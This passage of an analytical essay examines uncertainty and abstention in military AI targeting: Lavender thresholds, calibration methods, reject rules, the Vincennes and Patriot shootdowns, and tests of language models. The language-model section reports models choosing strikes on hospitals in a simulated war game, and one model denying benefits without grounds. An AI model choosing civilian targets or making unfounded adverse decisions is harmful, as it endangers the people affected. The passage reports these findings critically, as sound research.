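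The calculation needs real probabilities, but a Lavender score of 80 did not necessarily mean an 80% chance of membership. An officer who lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 therefore could not have known how many more non-members would be flagged for each additional member found.

Approving a whole list on its average also breaks the rule. With W = 5, a much lower weight, the cut-off is about 83%. The invented list of 37,000 passes as a whole because 90% of it is correct, but its 17,000 lower scorers are only 82% correct and would fail on their own. Striking them would mean 3,060 wrong strikes, which count as 15,300 at that weight, while leaving them alone would mean missing 13,940 real members, who count as one each.

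The risk to bystanders makes a strike much harder to justify. If a bystander's death counts as much as that of a man struck by mistake, then with W = 20, even a strike on a man who is certainly a militant is worth it only if the expected number of bystander deaths is below 1/20. An army willing to accept the alleged limit of 15 civilians for one junior operative behaves as if W were at most 1/15, which puts the cut-off for a man alone at no more than 1/16, or about 6%. On these assumptions, such an army would have no reason to care whether its list was 90% accurate. The military denies that it set fixed limits, and a ceiling would not describe the typical strike. Many lawyers and philosophers would also reject the assumption that the two deaths count equally, because they distinguish between attacking a civilian and foreseeably harming one beside a military target.

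### The objection to pricing lives

Many people will find this calculation repugnant. If a man has done nothing to lose his protection from attack, other people's gains can't offset his death, and killing twenty militants does not compensate him or his family. With W = 20, the formula also permits a strike on a man who has a 4% chance of being innocent, which it ought to rule out. And the army that chooses W protects its own soldiers with each strike, while the people endangered by a low W have no say in it. On this view, a commander has a duty to find out who the man is, and good results on average don't excuse him from trying. He may also be criminally liable if he knowingly accepts a rate of wrong killings.

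Defenders of the calculation can answer that every cut-off implies some value of W, whether or not anyone writes it down. One of Abraham's sources said of junior militants that "you're willing to take the margin of error" and live with it, but gave no value for W. Writing the value down would at least let a superior or a court challenge it. Another argument came from B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The concern about grief and revenge is serious, but it supports using consistent standards of evidence, not lowering them when names run short.

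The reply shows that armies can't avoid trade-offs, but not that the formula describes the right one, because the formula allows only striking or holding back and leaves out the option of looking more closely first. The same source argued that in war there is no time to do this for every junior target. Suppose, though, that an hour of an analyst's work on each of the 17,000 lower scorers would uncover half of the 3,060 mistakes. That would spare 1,530 men, with about 11 hours of work for each. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would finish in 17 days. Some real militants would stay free in the meantime, and the calculation should include that too.

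## How a classifier can express doubt

Analysts' time is most useful on the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong, but those cases are not easy to find. According to Mobility Engineering, when a system combines data from many sensors, its confidence that an item is a tank rather than a civilian is not always clear. A useful report of doubt would also give the reason, because the two main reasons call for different responses.

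### Ambiguous pictures and unfamiliar ones

Suppose the drone films the man at dusk, and the object on his shoulder is a blur. The training data contains thousands of such blurs, and half of them were rifles. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that the evidence is ambiguous. More training pictures would not reduce it, but flying closer might.

Now suppose the man is carrying a shepherd's crook in bright sunlight. The picture is clear, but the training data contains no crooks. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data. Flying closer won't help the classifier, though a person who looks at the picture will probably recognise the crook at once. Fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty, because it hides the object and may also be rare in the training data.

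*Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory and its partners, describes the training data as points on a map, with similar examples close together. If a new case falls among many rifles, the classifier should confidently answer "rifle". If it falls on the border between many rifles and many tools, the classifier should answer 50–50, and it has plenty of data to support that answer. If it falls far from every training example, the classifier has no data to support any answer. Kaplan and his colleagues want software to report the source of its uncertainty, so that the operator can decide at once or look for more information.

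### Why the usual score hides the difference

A standard neural network computes one raw number for each class. A final step called softmax then turns these into positive numbers that add up to one. If the raw numbers are a for "rifle" and b for "tool", then

p(rifle) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 4 and b = 1, this gives about 95%. The probabilities of "rifle" and "tool" always add up to one, so none is left for the possibility that the crook is neither. Only the difference between a and b matters, so raw numbers of −4 and −7 also give about 95%. Even if low raw numbers were a sign that the object resembled neither class, softmax would discard that information.

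The network doesn't have to divide the probability evenly either. Suppose the rifles in the training data were longer than the tools, so the network's raw number for "rifle" rises with length. A crook longer than any rifle may then get a difference of 6 instead of 3, and a score of 99.8%. It scores higher than the real rifles because it is even less like the tools, although it isn't much like a rifle.

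Developers can add a class called "other", but they then have to fill it with examples of everything else a person might carry. If they include fishing rods and umbrellas but not shepherd's crooks, the classifier may still label a crook as a weapon.

### Checking confidence against results

A classifier's confidence in an answer usually means the largest of its softmax probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right.

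Measuring this takes a set of images whose true labels the testers know. They sort the images into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of images in it:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |share correct − average confidence|

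Here is an invented test on 1,000 images:

| Average confidence in bin | Images | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 60% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 79% | | 0.065 |

The stated confidence is wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average. The expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how the testers choose the bins and is sensitive to small test sets (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

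A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that a program can be calibrated by giving every input the base rate. If 20 people in 1,000 carry rifles, a program that answers "tool, 98%" for everybody has an ECE of zero and never finds a rifle. A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration in particular conditions. Suppose a classifier's answers at 80% confidence are right 95% of the time by day and 65% of the time at dusk. Those answers look perfectly calibrated in a test with equal numbers from day and dusk, but they will mislead an operator on the evening shift.

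### The Air Force's missile test

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well with its first sensor, which searched for one surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Its accuracy fell to about 25% when it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

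Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", he said, and he blamed the Air Force for supplying the wrong training data. He could have meant that the program's average confidence was 90%, or that it was confident in nine answers out of ten. If he meant the first, the ECE was at least 0.65, because the ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

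The general's brief account of the experiment doesn't show how much the angle mattered, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson also didn't give the number of images or explain how the program computed its confidence. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes the test sound like a field trial, but Simpson spoke only of a change in the data.

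Published research makes the story believable, though. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained 50 networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images. The networks differed only in their random starting values. Their accuracy averaged 79% on real radar images taken from about the same low angle as the training images. On real images from a higher angle, it averaged 54% and ranged from 11% to 96%. The high-angle test used only 114 images of two kinds of target, but the spread is alarming. Two of the networks scored 80% and 81% at the low angle, but 68% and 45% at the high angle. A developer who tested them only at the low angle would have had no reason to prefer the first.

 

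Rainey and colleagues measured only accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues also measured confidence, using civilian satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 image-recognition networks on clear pictures and on pictures with artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur added. On clear pictures, the networks were right 84% of the time and had an ECE of about 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 15%, and the networks' ECEs ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost all the errors in confidence were overconfidence. No classifier could have been accurate under full cloud, because the cloud hid what was in the pictures, but a calibrated one would have reported very low confidence. A 65-point gap like the Air Force's is therefore quite ordinary when conditions change this much.

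### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is the easiest remedy. It divides the raw numbers by a constant, T, before the softmax step. With T = 2, the difference of 3 in the rifle example shrinks to 1.5, and the score falls from 95% to 82%. Developers choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on a set of labelled images kept out of training. Lehmann and colleagues used 400 images for this.

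The method never changes which label scores highest for an image. With two classes, it also doesn't change how the images rank against each other, so an army that wanted the 500 highest-scoring images would get the same 500 as before.

Its main weakness is that T is fitted on familiar images. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on clear pictures and tested it under moderate cloud. For networks originally trained on satellite or aerial images, the average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403. To repair the Air Force's program this way, developers would have needed labelled overhead pictures of missiles, and with enough of those they could have retrained the program.

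Roschewitz and colleagues looked for a better method by training 420 models on eight tasks and testing them under real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. For a single network, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated pictures, in this case of textures, to the images used for calibration. This improved calibration under changed conditions but often worsened it under familiar ones. An armed force would have to decide which conditions mattered more before it knew where it would use the system.

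### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting values. The ensemble's score is the average of the members' scores, and the disagreement between them gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here are invented scores for "rifle" from five networks:

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blur at dusk | 0.58, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 |
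| Shepherd's crook | 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.96, 0.04 | 0.60 |

The networks all give similar, uncertain scores for the blur, but their scores for the crook vary widely. An operator who sees only the average score can't tell the two cases apart, so the display also has to show the spread.

Bayesian neural networks apply the same idea within one model by assigning probabilities to many possible internal settings and averaging the predictions over all of them. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so developers use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

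Both approaches need a lot of computing. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much to train and run as one, which may be too much for a small drone. The networks can also share a blind spot. If none of the five was trained on examples of a crook, they may all misclassify it in the same way.

The evidence for ensembles is fairly good. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a large 2019 study in which ensembles stayed calibrated under changed conditions while corrections made after training fell short. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration under both familiar and changed conditions. Their best results came from ensembles of large pretrained networks adapted to the task.

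Lehmann and colleagues got less benefit from ensembles, which helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but one made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. The five members shared most of a network and differed only in the last layer, which may be why they made the same mistakes. A Bayesian last layer roughly halved the expected calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108.

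### Counting evidence

Evidential deep learning tries to get a measure of epistemic uncertainty from a single network in a single run. Kaplan and colleagues describe how it works. The network has no softmax step. For each class, it produces a number that is zero or more, called the evidence for that class. Let K be the number of classes and S the total evidence plus K. The uncertainty is then K/S, and the probability of a class is its evidence plus one, divided by S. For two classes:

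| Evidence for "rifle" | Evidence for "tool" | S | Probability of "rifle" | Uncertainty (K/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0 | 102 | 99% | 0.02 |

Softmax would give 50% in both of the first two rows. The evidential network distinguishes the unfamiliar object, which has no evidence for either class, from the ambiguous one, which has 50 units of evidence for each class. The operator needs both of the last two columns because an uncertainty of 0.02 means only that there is plenty of evidence, which may still be evenly split.

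DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of British and American defence research, proposes using evidential learning to classify targets, so that a system can alert its users when its recommendations are no longer reliable. According to the summary, researchers had tested the initial methods only on simulated and academic data.

The word "evidence" is misleading, because the network learns to output this number rather than counting similar training pictures. Training rewards the network for fitting the labels and penalises it for assigning evidence, and the developer chooses the weight of the penalty, λ. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for a wide class of these methods, the ideal total evidence for any familiar image is 1/λ, however many training pictures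 the developer used. With two classes and λ = 0.01, S is 102 and the uncertainty is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, S is 12 and the uncertainty is 0.17.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulates. But when Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasingly large datasets, accuracy rose while the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. A similar argument applies to Kaplan and colleagues' version, though it yields no simple formula. The "uncertainty 0.02" that an officer sees therefore largely reflects a setting chosen by a developer.

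Later work has added to the criticism. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that a network can't learn from training pictures for which it produces no evidence, the ones it most needs to learn from, because the signal that would correct it vanishes. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on ranked results, cites proofs that the training objective favours complete certainty about the probabilities. That fits the formula above, in which the ideal evidence grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The paper still uses the method as a heuristic that can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

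According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), many researchers consider evidential learning state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues accept that it can work for this, but suggest treating it as a detector of such inputs rather than a measure of uncertainty.

Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from predicting a mistake. Rainey and colleagues tested a detector that flags an image when the network's internal representation of it is too far from those of the training images. It flagged every image of random noise and every photograph of a household object. It also flagged between 82% and 96% of the high-angle radar images, depending on which of four networks they used. But the network for which it flagged the most was also the most accurate on those images, at 81%. The detector also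 flagged about half of a set of simulated images for one network and over 90% for two others, although the networks classified those images with at least 91% accuracy. It predicted mistakes better on the real low-angle images, where all four networks were right more often on unflagged images than on flagged ones.

### A set of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. It works with any classifier. Suppose developers want the set to contain the true label 90% of the time and have 99 labelled images that they kept out of training. For each image, they subtract the probability the classifier gave the true label from one, so a larger result means the classifier did worse. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new image, the set includes every label with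 a probability of at least 0.3. An object with 95% for "rifle" gets the set {rifle}, while one with 55% for "rifle" and 45% for "tool" gets {rifle, tool}.

The guarantee holds if all orderings of the 100 images (the new one and the 99 old ones) are equally likely, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. The new image's result is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Whenever it is, the set contains the true label. The classifier's probabilities don't need to be calibrated, but a poor classifier produces larger sets, which may be no use to an operator who must decide quickly.

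Exchangeability fails when conditions change. If the 99 images show missiles from an oblique angle and the new one shows them from overhead, the new image is not exchangeable with the others. An overconfident program would keep producing one-label sets, and if those labels were right 25% of the time, its coverage would be 25%.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies to the population as a whole, not to each person. In the first section's invented example, the software labelled 949 of 1,000 people correctly, so counting each label as a set of one gives 94.9% coverage. Yet 49 of the 67 people given the set {rifle} were carrying tools. Separate guarantees for rifle carriers and tool carriers would not solve this, because the sets already cover 90% of rifle carriers and 95% of tool carriers. A guarantee for one particular man would need a sample of labelled people exchangeable with him, which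 nobody has.

### Decoys

All these methods express doubt about images that are ambiguous or unfamiliar, so a good decoy won't trigger them. If an inflatable tank looks just like the tanks in the training data, the softmax score will be high, the ensemble will agree, the evidential network will produce plenty of evidence and the conformal set will contain one label. Kaplan and colleagues report that evidential networks produce less evidence, and therefore more uncertainty, for adversarial examples, which are images that someone has subtly altered to cause a mistake. But an opponent who knows how a system measures uncertainty can try to alter an image so that it causes a mistake and keeps the uncertainty low.

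### When nobody has the right labels

A classifier can thus usefully estimate how likely it is to be wrong about an object, if conditions resemble those in which its developers tested it and nobody is deceiving it. To test it, the developers need to know the right answers. For objects, armed forces can usually get these by parking a vehicle in a field and photographing it from many angles. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to obtain than pictures of pedestrians, but the difficulty is in getting access to the missiles.

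The available labels for a man's membership of an armed group are mostly the opinions of intelligence analysts. A score can match those opinions perfectly and still be wrong about the man. The 90% figure for Lavender has the same weakness. Temperature scaling would fit the scores to the analysts' opinions, and a conformal set's guarantee would apply to the analysts' label, which may not be the true one. Five networks trained on the same mistaken list could all give the same wrong answer.

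Some better labels exist, such as captured membership rolls. They would help check scores for the people they cover, but those people may differ from the rest in the same way that the known members on an agency's list do.

Intent is even harder to judge. If an army kills a man because software predicted he would attack, nobody can find out whether he would have. The army can observe only what people do when it leaves them alone, and it leaves them alone largely because they seemed less dangerous. Kaplan and colleagues give a related example, in which police recognise a known group at a public event where no such group has appeared before. The police may be certain who the group is, but existing models have no basis for predicting what it will do.

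*Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by Reed, a US Air Force officer, argues that every piece of information in a military system should carry a number for its uncertainty, and that software should combine these numbers into a percentage certainty that the target is correct. The proposal is sensible where the uncertainties can be estimated. Her example includes the accuracy of a drone's sensor, the integrity of its video and the soundness of the intelligence about where to point the camera. Engineers can measure the first and may be able to estimate the second, but the third can be harder to establish. If the object is a rifle with 95% certainty and the intelligence about the man is 90% reliable, multiplying the two gives about 86%, but if the intelligence is only 60% reliable, the result is 57%. When nobody can establish which reliability figure is right, a display that read "rifle: 95%;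 membership: no estimate" would be more accurate than either total.

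## When a system declines to classify

A classifier normally labels every input, however poor the evidence. Developers can also let it return no answer, and the case then usually goes to a person. Machine-learning researchers call this abstention, or a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends it for decision support where mistakes can have severe consequences. How much it helps in targeting depends on when the system abstains and what people then do with the case.

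### A rule with three choices

C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for abstaining in 1957, while working on machines that read printed characters. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which a system should abstain whenever the expected loss from answering is at least as great as the loss from abstaining.

Suppose again that a wrong strike costs 20 and a missed threat costs 1. Referring a case to an analyst costs 0.5, for the work and the delay. If a man has a probability p of being a real threat, the expected costs are:

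| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Strike | 20(1 − p) |
| Leave alone | p |
| Refer to a person | 0.5 |

Striking has a lower expected loss than referring only if 20(1 − p) < 0.5, which means p > 97.5%. Leaving the man alone has a lower expected loss than referring only if p < 50%. The system should therefore recommend a strike above 97.5%, recommend leaving him alone below 50% and refer everything in between. If the loss is r for a referral and W for a wrong strike, the two cut-offs are 1 − r/W and r. Once r exceeds W/(W + 1), about 0.95 here, referral is never the best option.

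With only two choices, the cut-off was 20/21, or about 95%, which matches the formula for unequal costs in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026). The third choice spares only the men between 95% and 97.5% from an immediate strike. Most of the cases it sends to the analyst are men between 50% and 95%, whom the army would otherwise have left alone. If the analyst approves every case, the army will strike every man above 50%, and an apparent safeguard will have lowered the threshold for a strike from about 95% to 50%.

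Mistakes by even a fairly careful analyst raise the expected loss from referral above 0.5. An analyst who wrongly approves one non-threat in twenty adds another 0.5 to the expected loss from referring a man with a 50% chance of being a threat (0.5 × 0.05 × 20).

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that to apply the rule, a system needs to determine only which side of each cut-off a case falls on, not its exact probability. This is still demanding when the cut-off is 97.5%. To be 95% sure that at least 97.5% of the cases above it are real threats, testers would need to check 119 of them and find no mistakes.

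If the scores carry too little information, the system may refer every case to a person. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a fixed version of the rule on IT support requests. In seven set-ups that used prompted language models, the rule referred every request. This stopped weak scores from causing automatic mistakes, but it left people with all the work.

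### Error and coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides itself. The table shows 1,000 invented detections, sorted by an accurate estimate of the chance that each is a real threat.

| Chance of a real threat | Detections | Real threats | With two choices | With three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 99 | Strike | Strike |
| 90% | 200 | 180 | Leave | Refer |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | Leave | Refer |
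| 20% | 200 | 40 | Leave | Leave |
| 2% | 300 | 6 | Leave | Leave |

With two choices, coverage is 100%. The system recommends one wrong strike and misses 366 real threats, so 37% of its decisions are wrong and the total penalty is 386. With three choices, it refers 400 cases and coverage falls to 60%. It still recommends one wrong strike but misses only 46 threats, so 8% of its decisions are wrong. The total penalty is 266, including 200 for the referrals.

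Developers commonly plot the error rate against the share of cases the system rejects, as *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes. A manufacturer can quote the figure from whichever point on that curve looks best. The same software is 63% accurate when it classifies every case and 92% accurate when it classifies 60% of them. If it classified only the cases in the top and bottom rows, it would be 98% accurate. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain therefore means little without the share of cases it classified.

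### Why the rule misses the shepherd's crook

Chow's rule refers an object to a human when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. In a system that detects rifles, it would refer a blurred shape at dusk that scores 60%, but it would accept a shepherd's crook as a rifle if the crook scored 99.8%. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, when an object could fit more than one class, from novelty, when it differs from the training data. A system needs a separate mechanism to abstain in each case.

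A system can use the classifier's own score to identify ambiguous inputs. To identify unfamiliar ones, developers can put a separate filter in front of the classifier that passes on only images close enough to the training images. If they set the limit so that 99% of familiar images pass, the filter will make 100 needless referrals for every 10,000 familiar images.

A separate filter works with any existing classifier and makes it clear why the system gave no answer. But the filter has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes, so it may reject images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged many such images.

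Developers can also train a single network with abstention as one of its outputs. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, calls such designs "merged" and designs with an added component "attached". A merged design may perform better because the network learns to classify and to abstain together. But nobody can separate the two functions afterwards, so an operator who sees "no answer" may not know whether to send the drone closer or ask somebody what the object is.

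### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Air-defence crews had labels for uncertain identifications long before machine learning. American and NATO displays can mark an aircraft as friend, neutral or hostile, but also as pending, unknown, assumed friend or suspect. "Unknown" means the crew has assessed the aircraft but could not identify it, and "suspect" means its behaviour or origin makes it potentially hostile.

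On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then detected a military transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and reported that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had set his equipment to the range of the airfield, so the code may have come from another aircraft there. One officer suggested that it was a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. When the airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, Captain Will Rogers shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

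In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that mislabeling the aircraft as an F-14 had probably not mattered. Without that label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it exactly the same way. The crew's category for uncertain cases included an assumption of hostility, and Rogers had less than five minutes to find evidence against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes one team trying to identify the aircraft for 3 minutes and 45 seconds while another fought the boats.

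Crowe was defending his own service. He found that none of the crew's mistakes would have settled the matter alone, but he failed to consider them together. Crew members also told Rogers that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing. If they had made neither mistake, Rogers would have had an unidentified aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor, which looks much less like an attack.

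The captain of another American warship, USS Sides, concluded that it was an airliner, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. He did not say so because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information from its Aegis radar. The same account attributes the mistaken altitude report to a change of track numbers. A computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, which re-examines the investigation's data, treats a mix-up of track numbers as one possible explanation. The official investigation could not explain the error.

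Aegis had not classified the aircraft. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types, and that its sensor data was accurate. In effect, people under pressure had to identify the aircraft themselves, and they got it wrong. Crowe recommended adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large display.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. A British board of inquiry found that the system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days after the Tornado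 was shot down, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 that had also been mistaken for a missile, killing its pilot.

A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado's crew. But the soldiers believed a missile was coming towards them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

### After the system declines

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a procedure for the US Army that they had not yet tested. Software scans sensor data for targets. Low-confidence detections wait for an analyst, while high-confidence ones can proceed without one. The commander sets the acceptable level of risk on a dial. A higher setting means fewer human checks along the way, but an officer still authorises every strike.

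They want the dial because satellites might produce thousands of detections at once and overwhelm the analysts. They envision a large war against an enemy with many vehicles, and expect a commander in a crowded city to choose a cautious setting. But their procedure relies on softmax scores as probabilities, so an unfamiliar object with a very high score could bypass analyst review. The officer at the end of the process would also receive more targets, with fewer people having checked each one.

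Suppose that the 1,000 detections in the table arrive every hour and an analyst needs six minutes for each referral. Clearing 400 referrals an hour would take 40 analysts. With only 20, the queue would grow by 200 cases an hour. After three hours, a new case would have to wait another three, and a vehicle would probably have moved by the time an analyst reviewed it.

If no analyst can review a case in time, the choice is again between striking and holding fire, so the two-choice cut-off of 95% applies. None of the referred cases in the table has more than a 90% chance of being a threat, so the default should be to hold fire in all of them.

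Self-defence can change this default because missing a threat may do far more harm. In 1987, an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark killed 37 sailors. If a missed attack kills 37 people, mistakenly shooting down an airliner kills 290, and all lives count equally, then W is about 8 and the cut-off is about 89%. If the attack would kill an entire crew of 400, the cut-off falls to about 42%. Rogers could not have known how many people were on the aircraft, but the comparison shows that the right default depends heavily on how much harm the attacker could do.

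Referral also relies on a person being able to find out more than the software can. An analyst may recognise a shepherd's crook at once. But when the question is what someone will do next, *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who receives the case can't see the future any better than the model can. An autonomous weapon without a radio link can't refer a case to anyone, so its designers have to choose a default in advance, although the US directive requires them to have the weapon stop the attack or seek operator input when it cannot proceed as intended.

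### Arguments against abstaining

Abstention can let attackers get away. In the table, 320 of the 400 referred detections are real threats, and some of them will escape or attack while an analyst is looking. Any assessment of referral has to count these escapes and attacks. But soldiers can still take cover, move or keep watching while a strike is delayed.

Overloaded reviewers are a more practical problem. The penalty for referring a case grows with the queue. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-off for striking falls only from 97.5% to 96%, while the cut-off below which a case is left alone rises from 50% to 80%. An overloaded army should therefore respond mostly by letting more doubtful cases go. Lowrance and colleagues would instead let the commander send more of them to the officer who authorises strikes.

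Enemies can also create doubt on purpose. If a system abstains on unfamiliar objects, an enemy can gain time by covering a tank with something unusual. The same trick might cause a classifier that cannot abstain to mislabel the tank without anyone noticing, whereas a sudden rise in abstentions at least gives commanders a warning. Even so, the tank may escape, and an enemy who puts out enough strange objects can fill the analysts' queue.

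*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups, which a developer who looks only at the average will miss. Abstaining worked better with models that were already equally accurate for every group.

Sargeant and colleagues examined the problem in British law, using lending and predictions of reoffending as examples. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data, so withholding uncertain predictions sends more people from those groups to slower and less consistent human judgement. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the prediction with a warning, though they say it is uncertain whether this improves decisions.

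A delay harms someone who needs a loan, but it may save someone an army is considering killing. Abstaining more often on members of an unfamiliar minority would therefore protect them if soldiers held fire by default, but endanger them if soldiers treated "unfamiliar" as suspicious, as the Vincennes' crew treated "unidentified". People the classifier confidently mistakes for fighters are even worse off, because the system never refers their cases to anyone.

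### Tests of language models

Armed forces are also considering large language models, which generate text and can suggest courses of action. Chow's rule is of limited use for them because a score reflects only the information supplied, which may lack an essential fact. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether models detect such gaps. With help from Colorado's labour department, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and withheld facts needed for a decision from 56% of them. The correct response to those was that the case was inconclusive.

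| System | Correct with complete facts | Correctly deferred with facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |

Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they called for a "clear determination" and did not mention deferral. When the researchers told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, GPT 5.2 deferred in 90% of the incomplete cases. But it also became too cautious on complete cases, where its accuracy fell from 85% to 68%. Sonnet 4.5 still deferred in only 44% of the incomplete cases.

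A checklist procedure worked better. One model call listed what the law required, a second compared each item with the facts, and a third reviewed the result before the system could decide. It was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. In targeting, a similar checklist could show what is missing, such as any evidence that a man belongs to an armed group, which would be more useful to an analyst than a low score. Afane and colleagues caution that they made their incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones, whereas real files contain ambiguous facts and conflicting accounts.

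*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets models choose in 90 simulated crises, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now old. In each simulation, one model played six countries over 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, five of which were strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Llama chose at least one civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth.

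The menu named each target plainly, so the models did not make these choices through mistaken identity. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. With up to three actions a turn, the six countries could take 252 actions per simulation. Picking at random would have produced an average of 42 civilian strikes, whereas Llama averaged 3.5 and Gemini 0.9. Any deliberate strike on a hospital full of patients is alarming, but without a human comparison group, we can't tell whether officers would have done better in the same game.

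Neither study tested software that an armed force uses. The benefits questions involved no enemy and no deadline, and the war game left out uncertain information. Image classifiers and programs that score phone records also work differently from language models. An armed force could run a more relevant test on its own closed cases by removing one fact about the person's status from each file and counting how often the system still recommended a strike.

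## Error rates reported for image and face recognition

Armed forces rarely publish tests of the recognition software they use. For Project Maven, the best-known American programme, most of the published figures come from people who spoke to one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. Nearly all of these figures are single percentages with no count of false alarms.

### What Maven does

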